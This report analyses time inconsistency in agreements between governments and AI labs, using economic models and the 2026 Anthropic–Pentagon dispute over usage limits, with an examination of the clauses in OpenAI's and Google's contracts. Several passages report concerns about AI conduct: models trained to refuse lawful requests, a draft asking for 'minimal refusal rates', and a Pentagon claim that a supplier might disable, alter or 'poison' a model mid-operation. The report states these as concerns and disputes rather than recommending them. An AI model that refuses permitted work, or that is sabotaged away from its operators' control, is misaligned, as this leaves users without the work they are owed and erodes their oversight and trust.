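# Time inconsistency in government AI procurement and safety agreements

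## What time inconsistency is, and how governments and AI labs make agreements

A promise is time-inconsistent when it is best to make today but its maker will gain by breaking it later, once the other side has acted on it. Economists first worked out the problem for taxes and inflation. It also arises when governments make agreements with AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Many of these agreements contain safety conditions, which are terms that limit the use of a system or require testing, monitoring or reporting. A lab might adapt its model for a classified network on the understanding that nobody will use it for mass surveillance, or it might promise government testers access to each new model before release. Later, one party may do better without the condition, or the officials and executives who agreed to it may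 have left. In February 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use, as the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman recounts in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026).

### Kydland and Prescott's argument

The standard account of time inconsistency is *Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977). The government in their model wants what its citizens want, knows how its policies work, and never changes its aims. Even so, it does worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule fixed beforehand. This is because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, they have already made their decisions, so a government choosing the best action at that point ignores how expectations of its choice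 shaped them.

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain. Suppose it is best if nobody builds there, but once houses stand on the land, levees are worth their cost. The government announces that it will build no levees. People can work out that it will change its mind once the houses are up, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, gives a case closer to an AI contract. People decide how much to save in one period, and the government sets the tax on those savings in the next. By then the tax can no longer discourage saving, so the government takes the entire return on savings before it raises taxes on wages. Savers foresee this and save nothing. The whole tax falls on wages, and everyone ends up worse off than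 under a moderate tax on savings that the government could not later increase.

In symbols, let S be the outcome for society, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies in two periods, and x₁ and x₂ the decisions of private parties. The private decision x₁ comes first but depends on the expected π₂. A government that picks π₂ when the second period arrives will satisfy

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government able to fix π₂ in advance would add one more term to the left-hand side:

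(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

That term is the effect of the later policy on the earlier private decision. It disappears only if private parties ignore future policy or if their decisions don't affect the outcome. Kydland and Prescott's vocabulary can mislead because they call the policy that a government chooses afresh each period "consistent", so the best plan is inconsistent in their terms.

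### Three reasons for dropping a condition

Most reversals look alike from outside because all an observer sees is that a condition once in force is gone, but their causes differ. The same official may face new incentives because the lab has already invested. New officials may have different aims, which this report calls turnover. Or someone may have learned something, for instance that a test does not detect the danger it was designed for, or that a war has made a restriction far more burdensome than anyone expected.

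Only the change in incentives is time inconsistency in the strict sense. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that time inconsistency can arise without a conflict of aims between government and citizens or an unforeseen shock. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it can arise even in a society of identical households. Kydland and Prescott treat a change of administration as a change in the objective. They also treat uncertainty as a side issue, since a plan can state in advance how policy will respond to events. A safety condition can do the same, for example by lapsing when a named test is passed, although no drafter can list everything that might happen.

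A minor rule about trade unions shows how turnover can reverse a policy without any president breaking his own word. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that the law did not oblige them to join a union. Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in 2001, and Obama reversed that one in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). Turnover has also affected AI policy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) records that a 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government, and that this requirement ended with the change of administration.

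The right remedy depends on why an agreement might be reversed. An official whose own future incentives are the problem should welcome a binding commitment, because the other side will not make an agreement without one. Binding a successor is harder to justify, because the successor never agreed to the condition and voters may have chosen that person to remove it. If the reason for reversal is new knowledge, a condition that nobody can change may do harm. These reasons often occur together. A new minister may dislike a predecessor's safety condition and also find that the lab has already spent its money, which makes the condition easier to remove.

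### A worked example

Suppose a lab would spend 40 adapting a model for classified use and would earn 100 from the contract. Losing its safety condition would reduce the lab's payoff by 80, through damage to its reputation, staff departures and harm it wanted to prevent. The government would gain 120 from the model with the condition in force and 150 without it. The figures are invented, but the result depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values.

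| Outcome | Lab | Government |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Deal, condition kept | 100 − 40 = 60 | 120 |
| Deal, condition dropped | 100 − 40 − 80 = −20 | 150 |

Both sides prefer a deal with the condition to no deal. But once the lab has spent the 40, it can't recover the money. If the government then drops the condition, the lab gets 100 − 80 = 20 by staying and 0 by leaving, so it stays. The government knows this and drops the condition, gaining 30. A lab that anticipates this expects to end up with −20, so it refuses to sign. The lab then forgoes 60 and the government 120, even though neither has deceived the other.

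A penalty makes the promise credible if it exceeds 30, because the government's 150 from breaking the promise, less the penalty, is then worth less than the 120 from keeping it. The penalty need not cover the lab's whole loss of 80, but the lab must be likely enough to collect it. If the lab has an even chance of collecting a penalty of 50, the expected penalty is 25, which is too little. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back is either impossible or significantly costly. A penalty makes going back costly, while technical control over the model, if the lab can keep it, is meant to make it impossible.

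What the lab would get by leaving matters as much as any penalty. If it could recover more than 20 of the 40 it invested, it would leave when the government dropped the condition, and the government would lose its 120. A government with no other supplier would therefore keep its promise even without a penalty. The same is true if the lab values the condition at more than 100. The government is tempted to break its promise only when the lab has already sunk its money and would still rather stay.

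Reputation can deter a government from breaking a promise just as a penalty can, an idea that economists developed in the 1980s. Suppose that every lab would refuse to deal with the government after one breach. The government then weighs 30 now against 120 in each later round, and it keeps the promise as long as it values the next round at more than a fifth of the present one. An official about to leave office may value the next round at nothing. Another remedy is to hand the decision to someone who cares more about the promise than the government does, which is the theoretical case for independent central banks run by people who particularly dislike inflation. Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having Congress pass them with a two-year delay before they take effect. Their reason was that choosing the best action at each moment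 leads to the worse result, not that policymakers are "stupid or evil".

If the government removes the condition with probability p, the lab's expected gain is 100 − 40 − 80p, which is positive only when p is below 0.75. Today's officials may mean to keep the condition, and a penalty of 31 may hold them to it, but an election could bring in people who value its removal at 100 and would accept the penalty to remove it. If the chance of that is one half, the lab still expects to gain 20, so it signs knowing that half of such deals will lose their condition.

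A record of broken conditions is therefore a poor measure of strict time inconsistency. When labs anticipate the problem, they do not sign the contract, so there is no promise to break. Broken conditions are more often a sign of turnover, new information, or a lab that misjudged the other side.

### How the agreements are made

A government can buy AI in several ways, each with different starting terms. Tillipman describes the US options in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026). Most federal purchases treat AI as ordinary commercial software, so they start from the supplier's standard terms, including its limits on use. Many agencies add AI features to an existing software licence and inherit its terms, or order through a master agreement negotiated by the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer. A fully negotiated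 procurement gives an agency more room to write its own terms but takes longer. Other Transaction (OT) agreements fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, and the parties negotiate most of the terms themselves. The Pentagon used OT agreements in 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Conditions can also be set outside a purchase, in laws and orders that apply to many companies at once or in statements that no court will enforce. The table gives the usual position in the United States, and its last column shows where a penalty like the one in the example could come from.

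| Instrument | Who can undo it | By what procedure | What the other side can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | A new act, signed by the president or passed over a veto | Usually nothing for the repeal itself |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it, or Congress | Public notice, comments and stated reasons; or a resolution or act of Congress | A court ruling that sets an unlawful repeal aside, but not damages |
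| Class deviation | The agency head or a delegate | A new internal authorisation | Usually nothing; contracts already signed keep their terms |
| Executive order | Any later president; Congress, where the order rests on a statute | A new order, or an act | Usually nothing |
| Agency memo | The official who issued it, a superior or a successor | A new memo | Usually nothing |
| Procurement contract | The government alone can end it; changing commercial terms takes both parties | Written notice to end it, or a signed amendment | Payment for work done and some costs, but not lost future profit unless the government acted in bad faith |
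| OT agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Whatever the agreement provides | Whatever remedies the parties negotiated |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually either party | Notice, or simply ceasing to cooperate | Usually nothing, since most are not binding |
| Public pledge | Whoever made it | A new version, or silence | Rarely more than public criticism |

Regulations are slow to undo because a repeal counts as a new rule. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, explain that an agency must generally publish its proposal, take comments, give good reasons for the change and consider the "serious reliance interests" of those who planned around the old rule. A lab that has spent its 40 has such interests, but the agency can still repeal the rule if it weighs them and explains its decision. These duties come from the Administrative Procedure Act, which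 exempts rules about public contracts. A separate procurement statute requires publication and comment for those rules. Congress can overturn a rule faster, by joint resolution. GAO, its audit office, counts 42 rules overturned since 1996 by resolutions that presidents signed.

A class deviation avoids most of this delay by letting an agency depart from the procurement rules across many contracts at once. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *1.404 Class deviations*, the head of a civilian agency or a delegate can authorise one after consulting an interagency council, or without consulting it if the matter is urgent. An agency that wants the change to be permanent should propose a formal revision, "if appropriate". When the government began rewriting its procurement rules in May 2025, agencies had 30 days to adopt each model deviation, according to the National Law Review. The first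 formal proposals did not come out until June 2026.

Contracts give a lab more protection, within limits. The standard commercial clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation allows changes "only by written agreement of the parties", so a lab can refuse a new term. The government can respond by terminating the contract for convenience, which requires no fault by the supplier. The Congressional Research Service's *The Government's Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025) describes courts as accepting almost any reason short of bad faith. The supplier recovers payment for completed work, a reasonable profit on it, and certain preparation and closing costs. In the worked example, the lab's protection depends on whether those costs include the 40. If the lab adapted the model at its own expense, hoping to earn the money back in usage fees, it may recover little, and its right to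 refuse a new term will protect it less.

OT agreements can be stronger or weaker than this. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains that officials customise the terms instead of using standard ones, so a lab with bargaining power could write in a penalty well above 30. But the Contract Disputes Act, which gives ordinary contractors a set path for claims, does not apply. Tillipman points out that a lab that doesn't negotiate a dispute procedure may have none. She also warns that when a model reaches the military inside another company's product, the lab's rights may sit in a private contract with that company, and the lab's direct agreement with the government may not settle how the model is used.

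Pledges are the least enforceable kind of agreement. Government officials and lab executives negotiated the White House commitments of July 2023 without legislation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that labs define such commitments, judge their own compliance and revise the text on their own. With pledges, the lab is the party tempted to break its word. It gains goodwill, and perhaps lighter regulation, when it promises to test its models, but testing puts it at a disadvantage later, when a rival that tests less is about to release first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that even a company that wants to keep its safety standards cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement.

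## The case for writing safety limits into the contract

Unlike a pledge or an agency memo, a contract records the government's signed agreement to a safety limit. Supporters also point to the speed of contracts. In late April 2026 Congress was still far from passing any limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on extra terms on surveillance within three days of signing a deal for classified networks. A contract can also be tailored to one customer and one model. For example, Anthropic lets government users analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which its rules forbid civilian customers from doing.

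A supplier may also choose what it sells. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may pick contractors closer to its own views. On this account, a lab is as free to refuse to sell a particular use as a buyer is to go elsewhere. Amodei also argued that obeying the law is not enough, because the law has fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A lab that objects to a lawful use therefore needs a contract term to prevent it.

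### Anthropic's two bans

Whether or not the law allowed it, Anthropic wanted to rule out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which gives one side of the dispute, says the company's Usage Policy had always prohibited both. In autumn 2025, during negotiations over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop the policy and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed except on those two points. The Pentagon then extended its demand to every deployment of Claude. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

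Amodei defended the two bans on different grounds. He called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but he objected to autonomous weapons mostly because current models are too unreliable to control them. He accepted that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability. The weapons ban could therefore end once the technology improves, although he named no test for ending it in his statement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* describes a group from outside the company, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, that supported both limits, arguing that AI could not safely handle fully autonomous targeting and should not be available for domestic mass surveillance.

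An explicit ban keeps its meaning when the law changes. If Congress or the Pentagon loosened its rules on autonomous weapons, Anthropic's contract term would still forbid that use, and the company could object to a breach without showing that anyone had broken the law. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built safeguards against both uses into its models, so it could partly enforce the bans itself.

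That power has limits, because a penalty deters a breach only if the lab is likely to find out about it, and Anthropic may not know when someone breaks its terms. In its complaint, Anthropic denies that the Usage Policy gives it any "special capabilities to control, oversee, or second-guess" government operations, though it had a reason to play down its influence, since it was answering the charge that it might interfere with the military. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he replied that he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

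On 26 February 2026 Amodei refused the Pentagon's final terms, and the government moved to cut the company off.

### OpenAI's limits, clause by clause

OpenAI signed its own agreement the next day and published extracts on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's, partly because OpenAI kept technical control over how the model runs. Unlike Anthropic's contract, OpenAI's permits all lawful purposes and then sets limits by reference to existing rules.

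| Subject of the clause | What it restricts | Qualification | Who interprets it in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | Uses that break the law or conflict with "operational requirements" or "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | The clause permits everything else | The Pentagon, which sets its own requirements and can set protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | Using the system to "independently direct" them | Applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Mainly the Pentagon, which writes the policy |
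| Other high-stakes decisions | Letting the system make them | Applies only where the same rules require a human to approve the decision | Mainly the Pentagon |
| Weapons testing | Deploying AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems without rigorous testing | Rests on a Pentagon directive dated 25 January 2023 | The Pentagon, which issued the directive |
| Private information in intelligence work | Handling it in breach of the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order or Pentagon directives | Allows whatever those rules allow | Courts, if a case reaches them; otherwise the executive branch |
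| Monitoring of Americans | "Unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | "As consistent with these authorities" | The same |
| Domestic law enforcement | Any use for it | Except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military policing, and other laws permit | The same |

The published extracts do not name an arbiter for disagreements. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, but it would first have to show that a use fell outside these exceptions.

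The weapons clause is weaker than OpenAI's red line because it forbids the system to direct autonomous weapons only where another rule already requires human control. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post whose anonymous contributors consulted a national security lawyer, finds no act of Congress that specifically addresses autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term. The Pentagon could therefore relax the limit by revising its directive, and OpenAI could not claim a breach of contract. In the worked example, the government would gain its extra 30 and pay no penalty.

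OpenAI answered that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its limits. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, replied that such phrases ordinarily mean the law in force when the parties carry out the contract. Parties who want to fix the law at signing use a freezing clause, and the published extracts contain none. Howard and Versweyveld acknowledged that an unpublished part might include one, but even then a court might not enforce it against the government.

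The best evidence for OpenAI's reading is the date attached to Directive 3000.09, which would be unnecessary if the contract meant whatever version was current. But the date appears in the sentence about testing, while the ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. So even if the contract freezes the directive, it may freeze only the duty to test. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that it does even this, because they read the sentence as a description of the directive, not a promise. A court could, however, read "must undergo" as creating a duty.

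The surveillance clauses are harder to undo, because they rest partly on statutes and the Fourth Amendment, which neither the Pentagon nor the president can repeal. But according to Astral Codex Ten, those rules already let agencies buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk, except for certain phone location records. The ban on "unconstrained" monitoring adds little, because almost any internal rule counts as a constraint. The February text therefore did not prohibit the practice that Amodei had singled out.

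### The March amendment

Critics noticed the gap immediately. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, and the two agreed on further language. OpenAI added the wording to its page on 2 March, but the parties had not yet formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the agreement on 3 March.

One new sentence bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Another records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This was a real gain for OpenAI. Buying such data is often lawful, so the amendment appears to forbid something the law allows, as Anthropic's ban would have done.

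The qualifying words make the gain less certain. "Intentionally" matters because surveillance law distinguishes between seeking Americans' data and collecting it while looking for something else. If an agency taps a cable to find foreign messages and also captures millions of American ones, it can generally keep them and later search them for a particular person. An official could argue that any surveillance of Americans in such a programme was incidental. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the word a "get out of jail free card" in an interview with The Intercept (2026).

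The new text opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which can be read in two ways. The Pentagon may be agreeing to obey the law and also refrain from domestic surveillance, or to refrain from domestic surveillance only to the extent that the law requires. The sentence adds almost nothing under the second reading. The mention of purchased data favours the first, stricter reading, since it would have little purpose if the clause merely repeated the law. The Pentagon could answer that the mention appears only in a statement of what it "understands". A direct prohibition that defined surveillance would have been less open to dispute.

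OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement, but it has not published the wording behind this assurance. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained such a provision, because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. The March language did not change the weapons clause.

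OpenAI's page shows no revision after 2 March, and later disclosures have not settled what the full contract contains. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether the OpenAI language in force on 1 May matched the February text, and complained that Congress had received no details of the contracts. In September The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers from the four labs through a lawsuit. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February includes a section titled "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it.

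The same release led to a dispute over an earlier contract document, which called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it when the company objected. The Pentagon said that no active contract with OpenAI contained it. The lawyer promised to release the correct document but gave no date.

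### What the other labs accepted

Other suppliers settled for less than Anthropic had asked for, at least in their public terms. In February, Elon Musk's xAI accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems, a defence official confirmed to Axios (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). No specific limits in that agreement have become public.

Google followed in April with an agreement for "any lawful government purpose". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises its terms from reporting by The Information. The two sides agreed that the system is not meant for mass surveillance at home and "should not be used for" it, and they applied the same wording to autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that this wording expresses disapproval without making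 such use a breach. Google also agreed that it had no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and that it would help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept full discretion over its own filters. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

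On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives their common purpose as "lawful operational use". OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab, but Google's reported terms are looser, so the labs evidently did not all get the same terms. Anthropic's refusal had not led its competitors to hold out for the same bans. A lab that insists on a limit has less bargaining power when the government can buy a similar model without that limit.

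### Making the government ask

Supporters of contractual limits can concede most of these weaknesses and still prefer a clause to none. The government ended the 2023 executive order on sharing safety details without any lab's consent. To change a contract term, it must approach the lab, which can refuse, ask for something in return, or tell the public. Before OpenAI's classified deal, a company spokesperson made this point to Axios, saying that such work "would require us to agree to a new or modified agreement" (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). If OpenAI's account of the "minimal refusal rates" draft is right, the Pentagon had to ask for that term too, and dropped the demand when the company refused.

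Outsiders can also check a contract's wording when it is published. Critics could identify the gap over purchased data because OpenAI had released the relevant clauses, and their objections led to an amendment within days. This benefit is smaller when the contract is secret. Senator Warren could not obtain the terms, and The Intercept had to sue for papers that arrived heavily redacted. If a lab quietly accepts a weaker clause, there may be no public sign of the change.

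The argument is also stronger for an explicit ban than for a limit that follows government policy. The Pentagon can revise Directive 3000.09 without consulting OpenAI. It could not remove Anthropic's bans by rewriting its own rules, so it had to ask the company to agree to new contract language. When Anthropic refused, the demand and the disputed uses became public before the Pentagon's deadline expired.

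## The case for leaving the government free to change the terms

The Pentagon objects to having to ask a company before it changes what the military may do, which is the feature that supporters of contractual limits value. In February 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary who later agreed the March amendment with OpenAI, told reporters that Congress and federal agencies already regulate surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it was "not democratic" for one company to add policies of its own (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). He did want safeguards "tuned for military applications".

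Elected leaders and their appointees, unlike company executives, answer to voters for the use of force. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) added that the suppliers of radar, jet engines and GPS never had a veto over how the military used them. If each lab wrote its own list of forbidden uses, commanders working with several models would also have to follow several sets of rules. However, Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that technology suppliers routinely restrict use, for instance by country or industry, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

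Michael's appeal to Congress is weaker for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, because the rules he cited on autonomy were regulations the Pentagon had issued over the years. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, wants Congress to settle these questions instead of leaving them to "ad hoc haggling". Until it does, the choice is between a company's policy and the Pentagon's, and only the Pentagon answers to an elected president.

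### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth had already made this view purchasing policy in the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. The memo set a 180-day deadline, which fell on 8 July, for adding "any lawful use" to AI contracts. Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

The contract term removes the supplier's written limits. As Defense One (2026) explained, AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that governs military force in general. The instruction about models may go further, because a lab could accept "any lawful use" in a contract and still train its model to refuse some lawful requests. Tillipman reads the instruction as covering such refusals and other built-in safeguards, and notes that the General Services Administration has proposed a similar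 rule for civilian purchases.

Hegseth's reason was speed. He wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. He told staff to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. A month leaves little time to negotiate new limits for each model. The memo does not distinguish new contracts from existing ones. When Hegseth signed it, Anthropic's two-year agreement of July 2025 had about eighteen months left.

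### Interference during an operation

A limit that a supplier can enforce while troops are relying on a model is itself dangerous. In a memo of 2 March justifying the supply chain risk designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Fortune (2026) reports that he also warned on a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model".

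Little evidence supported this fear in Anthropic's case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic hands over a model, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. By August the government had backed away from its claim of hidden access. Refusals trained into a model could still interrupt its work, but Pentagon testers can check for these before approving it. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless upheld a parallel designation in September, holding that it was the secretary's job to weigh the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

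Michael had a better reason for concern. By his account, Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Nobody can do that while a swarm of drones is approaching a base, an example Michael gave to reporters. The Republic reported him as saying that the dispute over autonomous weapons came after a debate about Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, and that he needed "a reliable, steady partner" to work with him on autonomy. But his example shows a problem with the procedure for exceptions, which the parties could have avoided by exempting defence against incoming weapons when they drafted the ban. The Pentagon also accepted an arrangement that gives OpenAI more power over a model in use than Anthropic had. OpenAI says it deploys only through the cloud and controls its own filters.

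Even if the objection to a private veto is sound, it is mainly a reason to buy from someone else. The district court called the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could simply not buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help move the military off Claude. The bans had been in Anthropic's terms for military users from the start, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance while they were in force. But the Pentagon first tried to keep the model without the bans, as the government does in the worked example.

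But changing suppliers takes time. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. If a limit put lives at risk before then, officials would have a case for suspending the limit mid-contract, but only until the replacement arrived. The record contains no such emergency. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but he didn't identify anything the company did to stop it.

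### Can one legislature bind the next?

A government that binds its successors takes decisions away from later voters, and English lawyers have long denied that Parliament can do so. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that acts limiting the power of later Parliaments "bind not". He reasoned that every Parliament has equal and absolute authority, and that one able to bind the next would be its superior. American courts adopted the principle. In 1879 the US Supreme Court held that Ohio's legislature could move a county seat from Canfield, even though an earlier statute had "permanently established" it there.

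Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* for discarding this rule. They imagine a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the requirement itself. The requirement has to cover itself because otherwise a simple majority could repeal it first and then the ban.

Posner and Vermeule answer Blackstone by pointing out that if every legislature may bind its successors, all of them still have the same formal power. They add that Congress may already pass a law that expires on a set date, which takes away a later Congress's option of keeping the law by doing nothing. Their best example is a legislature that keeps cyclists out of a park by replacing its concrete paths with gravel. A later majority that wants bicycles back must pay to repave, so the earlier legislature has constrained it without any special voting rule.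 They also give a reason to want entrenchment, which is that a government that can bind itself can assure a firm, such as the lab in the worked example, that it will not exploit the firm's investment later.

Sterk (2003) replied that one defence of entrenched laws was incoherent because it expressly took no position on whether courts should enforce them. He also warned that entrenchment could let one generation burden the next and let interest groups lock in favours. A lab could abuse a safety condition in the same way, for example by persuading a friendly administration to entrench a testing rule that its rivals cannot meet.

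Levinson and Sachs (2015) found only an "uneasy case" for policing formal entrenchment while tolerating practical forms of it, such as gerrymandering. Military software can also entrench a choice in practice, because once units have built their daily work around a model, a new administration inherits the cost of replacing it, whatever the contract says. In *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, Gilbert (2019) judged that legal scholars had made little progress in resolving the tension between predictable law and majority rule.

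A ban in a procurement contract restrains a new administration far less than an entrenched statute would. It covers one supplier for a fixed term, and the government can usually end the contract early. Courts can also award damages for a broken promise without ordering the government to keep it. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court discussed Blackstone's principle that one legislature cannot bind its successors, and still held that the government had breached its contracts with financial institutions, although the unmistakability doctrine makes such claims harder to win. The principle therefore supports a new administration that declines to renew its predecessor's terms, or that ends the contract and pays what it owes, but not one that keeps the supplier's work while dropping the condition attached to it.

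It also fits the Anthropic dispute badly, because there was no election between the Pentagon signing the agreement in July 2025 and demanding new terms. The same president and defense secretary were in office both times. Still, "any lawful use" leaves later administrations more freedom than a ban, because they can restrict their own officials with a memo but would need the supplier's consent to lift a supplier's ban.

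### What commitment costs

A binding rule also stops officials from acting on what they learn later. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out how much freedom a rule should leave. Their main example is a person tempted to spend instead of saving, but they apply the same mathematics to a government. Citizens' welfare is

θU(g) + W(c),

where g is public spending, c is private consumption, and θ measures how valuable public spending turns out to be. The government instead maximises

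(1/β) × θU(g) + W(c), with β below 1,

so it always wants more public spending than citizens do. Resources are limited, so more of g means less of c. Only the government learns θ. If outsiders could verify it, a constitution could state the right level of spending for every case, and nobody would have to trade commitment against flexibility.

The model carries over to AI if g stands for how freely the military uses a system, c for the protection that safety conditions give the public, and θ for military need, which the Pentagon may know from classified sources that a lab cannot check. Suppose the need is either low or high. If the government's bias is small, citizens can offer it two levels of use and trust it to pick the right one. If the bias is larger, the government would claim a high need every time, and the best rule depends on how β compares with the ratio of low θ to high θ. When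 β is above that ratio, it is still worth leaving the government a choice, although citizens must accept more use than they would like. When β is below it, the best rule fixes one level of use regardless of need.

A government with a β of 0.4 weighs military use two and a half times as heavily as citizens do. If the high need is twice the low one, the ratio of low to high is 0.5 and the rule should leave no choice. If advances in AI make the high need five times the low one, the ratio falls to 0.2 and some discretion becomes worthwhile. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why fast-changing technology strengthens the case against rigid terms, because discretion gains value as the range of possible needs widens. Halac and Yared extend the model to shocks that persist, which suits AI better because a new capability does not disappear the following year.

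There is still a case for limits when circumstances change fast. Amador and colleagues find that when need can take any value within a range, the best rule always includes a cap on spending. Without one, the government's highest spending choices would exceed what citizens want even when need is greatest, so the freedom to make those choices does citizens no good. If the possible needs also follow a suitable distribution, the best rule is a simple cap with complete freedom below it, and the cap should be lower when the government's bias is stronger. Anthropic's final position was similar in form, since it gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. The model does not establish that those were the right two, and a cap will sometimes prevent spending that is really needed.

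The economic argument, unlike the appeal to elections, applies to terms still in force, because new knowledge can arrive halfway through a contract. Amodei himself based the weapons ban on the unreliability of current models, and that judgement may not hold for their replacements. But it does not follow that the government should decide alone. In the worked example, removing the condition is worth 30 to the government and costs the lab 80. If a war raised the government's gain to 200, it could pay the lab 100 for its consent and both would be better off. If it could decide alone, it would also remove the condition when it gained only 30 and the lab lost 80.

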